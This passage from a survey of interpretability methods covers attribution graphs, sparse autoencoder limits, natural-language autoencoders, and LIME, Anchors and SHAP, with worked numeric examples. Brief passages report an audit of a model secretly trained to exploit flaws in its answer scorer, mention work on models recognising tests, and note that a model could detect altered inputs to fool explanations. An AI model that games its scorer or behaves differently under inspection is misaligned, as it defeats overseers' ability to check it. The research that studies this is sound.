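2. They add error terms that make up the difference between the original and the replacement, so that both give exactly the same output for this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection.
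4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Step 3 works because contributions add up when attention is fixed and transcoder features replace the feed-forward parts. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a later feature, it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If another feature contributes −0.2, the later feature receives 1.0 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

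The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". This answer could come from two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or from a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin.

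The attribution graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, and "capital" features led to a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then fed into "say Austin". The other route was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

They then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

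For the last test, they took the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is the most convincing of the results, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't produce Sacramento. It shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much they normally contribute compared with the shortcut, since the interventions use values that the model would not reach by itself. In similar swaps where the new place wasn't a US state, the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly.

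The technique also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. It holds the layers before a chosen point at fixed values, so direct effects on features in those layers must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

In another of their cases, Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied.

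Interventions on an arithmetic example gave less clear results. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. Inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

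### What the features leave out

These are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason is that the features don't fully reproduce the model. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. The replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But an explanation based on a replacement that differs this often from the original needs checking, which is why Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms. On one prompt, a garbled request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't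 show where Haiku's refusal came from.

The error terms make the outputs equal, but the two models may still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Graphs are therefore decent for identifying which features matter, but much worse for predicting exactly how a change will spread through the network.

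Attention is a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because it finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph for Haiku shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. It takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attended there. A graph for "This is not bad" would have the same gap if the decisive step was a head attending from "bad" to "not".

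Features can also be too narrow for the question being studied. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made the features even more specific, so a dictionary that captures more of the computation can be harder to use.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with reconstruction. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Researchers often reported a figure that made the autoencoders look better, the share of the model's loss (its prediction error) recovered compared with deleting the hidden state. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the hidden state set to zero, and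 2.4 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder then recovers 95%, even though the increase from 2.0 to 2.4 is equivalent to losing a great deal of training.

In the replies, the commenter leogao agreed that this baseline gives misleadingly large numbers and proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also agreed but pointed out that converting a loss into compute is difficult. He guessed that sparse autoencoders can still be useful.

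Explainable features are not enough either, because a label describes when a feature is active, which may reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Even a transformer with random weights turns different words into different vectors, so an autoencoder trained on its hidden states can find features that respond to a single word and are easy to label. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that a feature may help to reconstruct a hidden state without being a unit that the model computes with. They prefer to train a model with readable concepts built in. For a finished model, researchers can respond to this objection by intervening on features, as in the Dallas experiments, but they can test only a tiny part of a 30-million-feature dictionary by hand.

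### Comparisons with simpler methods

Dugan and colleagues report that in earlier studies, classifiers trained on sparse features matched linear probes on the original hidden states but didn't beat them. One might expect these classifiers to do better if features were the model's real units. Dugan and colleagues accept the finding and argue that the benefit of sparse features is being able to read the classifier.

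They trained classifiers to detect AI-written text, using Gemma 2, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. The classifiers based on sparse features used only features whose labels scored above 0.7 on the correlation test. The F1 scores were:

| Classifier | Texts from the training distribution | New test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| features from the trained detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
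| features from the original Gemma 2 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| punctuation, grammar and similar counts | 77.9 | 72.0 |

The third classifier did far better on new texts than the detector. This may be because its language model had not been trained on the task, rather than because the features are sparse. A linear probe on the same hidden states would help separate the two explanations. The third classifier also doesn't explain the detector, because its features come from a different network. Anyone who has to justify the detector's decisions needs the second classifier, which is nearly as accurate as the detector on familiar texts and does about as badly on new ones. But similar scores don't prove that the two classify a particular essay for the same reasons.

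Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, question whether a separate dictionary is needed. The case for sparse autoencoders rests on individual neurons (the units in the feed-forward parts) responding to unrelated things, which most researchers attribute to superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread some of its best-known evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a model with a better architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

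*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are an interpretable basis for language models, and reports that they are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes its finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether this holds for those labs' unpublished architectures. By Bushnaq's argument, a small percentage of the loss can also represent a lot of training.

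In a similar comparison in 2025, Ameisen and colleagues removed weak neuron activations and found that their transcoders still did better than neurons on every measure they used, including how easy the units were to interpret. This earlier result doesn't refute that of Tigges and colleagues, who studied different models and describe a neuron by its connections as well as by the texts that activate it. If Tigges and colleagues are right, researchers could avoid training a dictionary and most of the reconstruction problem that comes with it.

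### Translating hidden states into sentences

Some newer methods turn a hidden state directly into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the final layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens, which first applies a correction estimated from how changes at that layer affect later computation. They report that it reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors, but its output is still a list of tokens.

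*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs of explanation. This method also compresses a hidden state and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model they explain. The verbalizer receives a hidden state and writes a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone.

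Without further training, the copies produced nonsense, so both models first learned from summaries of texts written by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could closely reproduce the original. The share of variance explained rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The descriptions contain many false claims. For example, one description, for a text about Korean history, named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred across several tokens.

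The method can also be used to intervene on the model's hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot and found "rabbit" in the description of the hidden state at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited descriptions into vectors. They added the difference between these vectors to the model's hidden state. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

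The descriptions have been most useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, as though the user's English were a translation. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

In another test, AI agents had to discover why a model behaved oddly. Developers had secretly trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with access to the descriptions could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the reason behind them.

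That comparison probably favours the verbalizer somewhat. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had some knowledge of the hidden training and may have included that knowledge in its descriptions without reading it from the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can infer more than the hidden state contains. This risk is much smaller with a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder.

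The method also takes a lot of compute. Training on Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each hidden state then takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token of a long document is impractical.

### What the research teams now aim for

Two teams that worked on reverse-engineering models completely have moved towards narrower goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognizes that it is being tested.

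Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier.

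Both teams still look inside models, but a full account of how a large language model works is no longer their immediate goal, even though they were well placed to produce one. For most practical purposes, a method that finds the cause of one bad behaviour is more useful than a complete but unreadable graph. Cammarata is the main dissenter, arguing in the essay that the outlook for a full account is far better than most of the field believes.

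### Are these methods model-specific?

The four questions from the discussion of access give these answers:

| Method | Takes from the model | Runs on | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | hidden states, and permission to overwrite them | any network with hidden states | two matching prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder features | hidden states, and permission to overwrite them for tests | any network with hidden states | many texts, a trained autoencoder, labels |
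| Attribution graphs | weights, hidden states and attention | transformers, in the form described here | a trained transcoder, labels |
| Descriptions in sentences | hidden states and a copy of the model | models that generate text | two further trained models |

All four are model-specific because they need access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues' term "grey-box" doesn't distinguish between reading hidden states and overwriting them, which matters here because a provider could allow only reading. A researcher could then train a probe or an autoencoder and find a feature for negation, but couldn't test whether the model uses it. Supervised "de facto white-box" access would allow both.

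The methods work on a fairly wide range of models. Ameisen and colleagues used the same procedure on an 18-layer model and on Haiku, and activation patching would work on an LSTM. But each model needs its own dictionary of features. Dugan and colleagues had to adjust their autoencoders after training Gemma 2 as a detector, even though the architecture was the same. Verbalizers seem to transfer between versions of a model that differ only in their later training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

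Attribution graphs are also hard to place by level. They consist of features from the processing level, but each graph explains why the model gave one particular answer, which makes it an output-level explanation in El Zini and Awad's scheme. The explanation is also local, since the graph for Dallas applies to only one prompt in one model. A developer who replaces Haiku with a newer model has to train another transcoder before checking whether that model also uses Texas as an intermediate step to Austin.

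## Explaining a prediction by querying the model

Query-based methods send a model altered versions of a text and turn the resulting changes in its output into an explanation. They don't need hidden states or a dictionary of features, so a developer who switches models can use them on the new one immediately. Most of them produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Query-based methods are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, and they explain the output level.

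The invented classifier is small enough that we can work out each method by hand. Its positive scores are 0.80 for "This is not bad", 0.40 for "This is not", 0.10 for "This is bad" and 0.50 for "This is". "This" and "is" stay in every version, so only "not" and "bad" receive attributions.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method, also known as occlusion, removes one word at a time and subtracts the new score from the original one:

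importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without i)

For "not" this gives 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and for "bad" it gives 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. These add up to 1.10, more than the highest score the classifier can return. This happens because the high score depends on both words. Removing either one removes the same effect, so each word gets full credit for it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out LIME's procedure in full. For a text, it works as follows:

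1. Describe the text as a list of its distinct words, each either present or absent.
2. Make altered copies by keeping a random selection of the words. The number of words to keep is also random.
3. Query the model for a score on each copy.
4. Weight each copy by how similar it is to the original text.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present, using at most K words.

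The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In mathematical form, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy of the text, and z′ is the list of words present in z. L is the error of the simple model g, with each copy weighted by πₓ(z). This weight shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original text grows, and the width σ determines how fast the weight shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and for text it rules out any explanation with more than K words.

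For the invented classifier, suppose the full sentence has a weight of 1, the copies with one word removed have 0.5, and the copy with both removed has 0.1. With b as a constant and w₁ and w₂ as the coefficients of "not" and "bad", LIME has to minimise

(0.80 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5(0.40 − b − w₁)² + 0.5(0.10 − b − w₂)² + 0.1(0.50 − b)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives three equations:

2.1b + 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1.10

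1.5b + 1.5w₁ + w₂ = 1.00

1.5b + w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.85

Their solution is w₁ = 0.54 for "not", w₂ = 0.24 for "bad" and b = −0.03. (The linear model that Ribeiro and colleagues print has no constant. Without one, the coefficients are 0.52 and 0.22.) The fit looks like this:

| Text | Weight | Classifier's score | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| This is not | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
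| This is bad | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| This is | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the last copy had a weight of 0, the line would pass exactly through the other three scores and reproduce the leave-one-out values of 0.70 and 0.40. If all four copies had equal weights, the coefficients would be 0.30 and 0. The choice of σ can therefore change the explanation a lot, and no setting is obviously correct.

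LIME can still be useful when words act more or less independently. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. For one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. The accuracy test did not reveal the classifier's reliance on header words because the test posts had the same headers.

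### Anchors

Anchors, a later method by the same three researchers, looks for an if-then rule instead of coefficients. An anchor is a set of words that nearly always keeps the prediction the same as long as they stay in the text, whatever happens to the other words. A set of words A is an anchor for the text x if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z contains all the words in A ) ≥ τ

where f is now the predicted label, z is a randomly altered copy, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one word at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision from altered copies that keep the candidate's words, extends the best candidates, and stops once a rule is precise enough. If several rules qualify, it picks the one that applies to the most texts.

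Suppose the invented classifier labels a sentence positive if its score is above 0.50, and the altered copies keep or drop "not" and "bad" with equal probability:

| Words in the rule | Copies that contain them | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 25% |
| "not" | This is not bad; This is not | 50% |
| "bad" | This is not bad; This is bad | 50% |
| "not" and "bad" | This is not bad | 100% |

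The anchor is therefore "not" and "bad" together. Madsen and colleagues group Anchors with LIME and SHAP as methods that show which tokens are most relevant to a prediction, but an anchor rule also shows that the two words work in combination. It doesn't show the size of the effect, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. When a prediction depends on many words, the rule may have to contain most of the text, which makes it precise but applicable to hardly any other text.

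### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to text, they start with none of the words and add them back one at a time. Each word gets the change in score that it causes when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ]·[ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over every set S of words that excludes i

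F is the set of all the words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i. With two words there are two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| "bad" first | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| average | 0.30 | 0 |

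The two values add up to 0.30, exactly the difference between "This is not bad" (0.80) and "This is" (0.50).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for using these values in machine learning. They showed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. For example, if a new version of the classifier scored "This is not bad" at 0.90, with the other scores unchanged, the value of "not" would rise to 0.35 and that of "bad" to 0.05.

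They also found weights that turn LIME's regression into a way of computing Shapley values. This version, Kernel SHAP, gives a copy with k of M features the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k)·k·(M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, so the fit must match both of those scores exactly. In the example, this forces b = 0.50 and w₁ + w₂ = 0.30, and the best fit to the remaining two scores is then 0.30 and 0.

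Kernel SHAP weights the copies very differently from LIME. With 16 features, a copy that has only one of them gets a weight of 0.0625, the same as a copy that lacks only one, while a copy with half of them gets about 0.00002. LIME gives a nearly empty copy very little weight, because LIME is meant to describe the model's behaviour near the original text.

Lundberg and Lee treat a missing feature as unknown rather than deleted, and average the model's predictions over the values the feature might have had. If that average were 0.60 with both words unknown, the SHAP values for "not" and "bad" would have to add up to 0.20 instead of 0.30. Two sets of SHAP values for the same prediction are therefore comparable only if they use the same baseline.

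SHAP methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's output scores, while Deep SHAP works back through the layers of a neural network, which makes it faster but model-specific.

### Why the three calculations disagree

| Method | "not" | "bad" | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.70 | 0.40 | the drop in the score if only this word goes |
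| LIME | 0.54 | 0.24 | the word's coefficient in the line that best fits similar texts |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0 | the word's share of the difference from "This is" |

All three calculations are correct, and they give "bad" 0.40, 0.24 or 0 because they measure different things. A writer who wants to know how cutting "bad" from the sentence would change the score needs leave-one-out. If she relied on the Shapley value of 0, she would expect no change, but the score would fall by half. A bank that must divide the difference between a customer's score and a neutral score into parts that sum to it needs Shapley values, since the leave-one-out values in this example add up to almost four times the difference. LIME's values are suited to predicting the scores of slightly shortened versions of the text.

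Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with the three properties, but that doesn't make them the right choice for every purpose. Someone who wants to know the effect of an edit doesn't need numbers that add up. The value of 0 for "bad" is an average of +0.40 and −0.40, and those two numbers are more useful than their average for understanding how the classifier treats the word.

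### When the model writes text

A classifier returns a score, but a language model returns a text, so a researcher has to decide what to measure instead. If token probabilities are available, the usual choice is the log-probability of the original response y given an altered prompt x:

log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

The researcher gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original response and reads off the probability of each response token, without having the model generate new text. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of the response from 0.020 to 0.005, the sentence's leave-one-out score is log(0.020/0.005) = 1.39. The method requires an interface that reports probabilities for text the researcher supplies, not only for tokens the model has just generated.

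If the model returns only text, the researcher has to run it on the altered prompt and compare the new response with the old one. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) built versions of LIME for both situations. Their text-only version uses BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by the similarity of their contextual vectors.

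Either measure can mislead. Rezaee and colleagues point out that the log-probability of the original wording drops sharply if the altered prompt leads the model to express the same idea in other words. BERTScore is less affected by paraphrase, but it probably also changes too little when the new response differs from the old one by a single "not".

A response may also contain many claims with different origins, so Rezaee and colleagues explain one sentence of the response at a time. They divide the prompt into sentences too, because deleting single tokens leaves it ungrammatical and a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. Using sentences instead of tokens also reduces the number of units from hundreds to perhaps 15. The disadvantage is that "This is not bad" becomes a single unit, so the method can't show that the response depended on "not".

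### What the queries cost

For a prompt of about 200 words in 15 sentences, the numbers of queries are:

| Method | Queries for n units | 15 sentences | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 16 | 201 |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 121 | 20,101 |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP with 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 100(n − 1) + 2 | 1,402 | 19,902 |
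| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32,768 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute only for short inputs. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing them is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists approximations, including weighted regression, as in Kernel SHAP, and sampling combinations of features.

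A small classifier can process a thousand queries with very little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. With a commercial language model and text-only access, the researcher pays for a complete response to each query. Responses also vary between attempts, so a careful researcher has to repeat every query. At 100 repetitions, even leave-one-out on 15 sentences takes 1,600 responses, 100 for the original input and 100 for each version with one sentence removed.

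### A surrogate that needs only text

Rezaee and colleagues' own method moves most of this computation to a training stage. They collect 20,000 responses from the model they want to explain. They then train a small network, the surrogate, to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from false ones, such as part of a prompt combined with part of the response to a different prompt. To do this well, the surrogate has to learn which prompt sentences go with which response sentences.

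They then use the surrogate to train a second network, the interpreter, which selects prompt sentences for a given response sentence. Training rewards the interpreter when the selected sentences fit the response sentence well and the remaining ones fit it badly, and penalizes it for selecting many. Training both networks took about 30 hours on two modest graphics processors. Once trained, the interpreter explains a response without querying the model again.

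The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had to write short biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues prompted each model with only the selected sentences, then with only the others, and measured how strongly each new biography implied the sentence they were explaining. The difference should be large if the selected sentences were the important ones:

| Method | Llama | Gemma |
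|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash which sentences mattered | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| The trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching words between prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

On the main measure, the interpreter clearly does better than chance or word matching, but slightly worse than text-only LIME. LIME's lead is much larger on two other measures, based on sentence-embedding similarity and on log-probabilities (0.301 against 0.023 on the first, for Llama). Rezaee and colleagues call the quality of their attributions competitive, which is fair for the main measure but generous for the other two.

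The interpreter's advantage is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. Training it takes 20,000 queries, which is what Rezaee and colleagues' version of LIME uses on 20 prompts at its maximum of 1,000 queries each, and what leave-one-out uses on 1,250 prompts at 16 each. Leave-one-out with log-probabilities also beat the interpreter on Llama, scoring 0.123, but the researchers did not test a text-only version. Leave-one-out would be the first thing to try for a developer with a few dozen prompts to explain.

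Another difference is that LIME tests how the model responds to changes in the prompt being explained, whereas the interpreter predicts what mattered from patterns in other prompts. One user wrote the fragment "fuel octane" and then asked what would happen if they put a certain fuel in their Nissan Versa. The interpreter gave the fragment an importance score of 0.88 and the question 0.12. When Rezaee and colleagues asked two language models for importance scores, the models gave the fragment 0 and the question 0.70. Removing each sentence in turn would take three queries and show which scores were more accurate.

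### A score from token probabilities

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deleting anything. They compare the probability of the response r given the real prompt p with its average probability over every token v that could stand in the same place:

A = log [ P(r | p) / Σᵥ P(r | p with v)·P(v | rest of p) ]

The second factor in the sum is the probability of v given all the other tokens in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it from the model's next-token probabilities. Tokens that make no sense in that position therefore add little to the sum.

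Suppose a model continues "This is not bad" with a particular response with probability 0.30. Given the rest of the prompt, the third word is "not" with probability 0.5, "so" with 0.3 and "very" with 0.2. Replacing "not" with "so" or "very" lowers the probability of the response to 0.02. The average probability of the response is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, and the score for "not" is log(0.30/0.16) = 0.63. If the rest of the prompt made "not" 99% certain, the average would be almost 0.30 and the score almost 0, even though the response would depend on "not" just as much. Unlike leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values, the score measures what a token adds to the information already in the rest of the prompt.

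A negative score means that the response would have been more likely with other tokens in that position. In one prompt, a passage about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B splits into "Pass" and "age". The model gave a confused answer to the question that followed, and "age" had a negative score because "entence" would have made that response more likely. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly that the probe was launched in 1997. It gave the same clear answer when they changed only the second token, making the label "Passentence". A successful edit like this is better evidence for an attribution than a heatmap that looks sensible.

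Shilpika and colleagues compared the score with LIME, leave-one-out and three other methods on six models, using four measures of faithfulness, and report that it usually did best or came close. But they tested only seven prompts, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The method also takes a huge amount of computation because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes a million runs. They suggest trying only the most probable tokens in future.

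They call the score model-agnostic, and it does work on any model that generates text token by token. But it needs grey-box access, because it uses the model's probabilities for arbitrary prompts and responses. They note that these are easy to get from a model that runs locally but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

### Querying a whole dataset

Someone who wants to know what a closed model generally relies on can make the same change to many texts. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, did this with five commercial models that label people's personalities from their writing. In one experiment, the models judged from forum introductions whether each of 226 graduate students was high or low in traits such as extraversion. Harbison and Goel compared the labels with the students' questionnaire results. They then replaced about 40% of the words with underscores, keeping function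 words and words related to emotion or thinking, and queried the models again.

Across the ten conditions (five models with two prompts each), the extraversion labels had a statistically detectable association with the questionnaires in seven before masking and in two afterwards. This suggests that the models' limited success relied partly on what students wrote about, such as their hobbies. But the median correlation fell by only 0.078, so the drop from seven to two partly reflects where the detection threshold lies.

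This takes only two queries per student in each condition, but the explanation is global, so it can't show why a model labeled one student an extravert. It also measures how well the labels agree with the questionnaires, which could stay the same even if masking changed many individual labels. Harbison and Goel add that texts full of underscores may be unlike anything in the models' training data.

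### Texts that nobody would write

The problem with underscores affects all methods that remove words. "This is not" is an unfinished sentence, and the reviews used to train a classifier may contain very few of those. The fragment's score of 0.40 could reflect the loss of "bad", the broken grammar or both, but leave-one-out attributes the whole difference to "bad". SHAP's usual way of filling in missing words has a similar problem because it treats features as independent, so it can put a word from one review into another where it makes no sense.

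A word's value can depend on how the word is removed. In the invented example, replacing "not" with "so" gives the same score as deleting it, 0.10, so the value for "not" stays at 0.70. If replacing "bad" with "good" gave a score of 0.15, the value for "bad" would rise from 0.40 to 0.65. Neither value is wrong, but an explanation that reports one of them should also include what replaced the word, if anything.

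*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write natural alternatives to a text. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the model might make the waiter friendly and leave the food and decor unchanged. The difference between the classifier's two predictions is then the effect of the service on the predicted rating. The method also explains the effect of a concept, which may be spread over several sentences, instead of the effect of a word.

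The method was tested by comparing its estimates with those from edits that people had written for the same reviews. ChatGPT's edits, guided by a few examples, had an average error of 0.30. Searching an existing collection for a suitable review needs much less computation but had an error of 0.52, and picking a review at random had 0.66. The search was limited by its collection, since its error fell to 0.09 when the human-written edits were included. A small model trained on human edits did slightly better than ChatGPT, with an error of 0.28. These results are from 2023, and today's models probably write better edits. The remaining risk is that the model writing the edits changes something besides the service, such as the review's tone, and the method then attributes the effect of both changes to the service.

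Unnatural inputs also allow deliberate deception, because a developer can build a model that recognises altered texts and behaves harmlessly on them.

### Results that change from run to run

LIME and the practical versions of SHAP use random samples, so a second run can give different numbers. In the invented example, adding "bad" changes the score by +0.40 in one order and −0.40 in the other. An estimate of its Shapley value from ten random orders will typically be off by 0.13, so "bad" might look mildly positive in one run and mildly negative in the next. With 100 orders, the typical error falls to 0.04.

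Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the copies by similarity. But the weights also reduce the amount of useful data. In Rezaee and colleagues' version, a copy of a 16-sentence prompt has a weight of 0.98 if it lacks one sentence, 0.25 if it keeps half of them, and 0.0001 if it keeps only one. A thousand queries therefore provide much less information than a thousand equally weighted ones.

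Language models add randomness of their own. Their written replies can vary, and Shilpika and colleagues found that even the log-probabilities for an identical prompt and response can vary slightly on graphics processors, because the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding.

Running the explanation several times with different random samples shows how much it varies. If the order of the top words changes, the ranking isn't reliable, and more queries will usually help. More queries won't correct for a badly chosen σ or baseline, which produces the same misleading explanation every time.

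### Interactions that a list of scores hides

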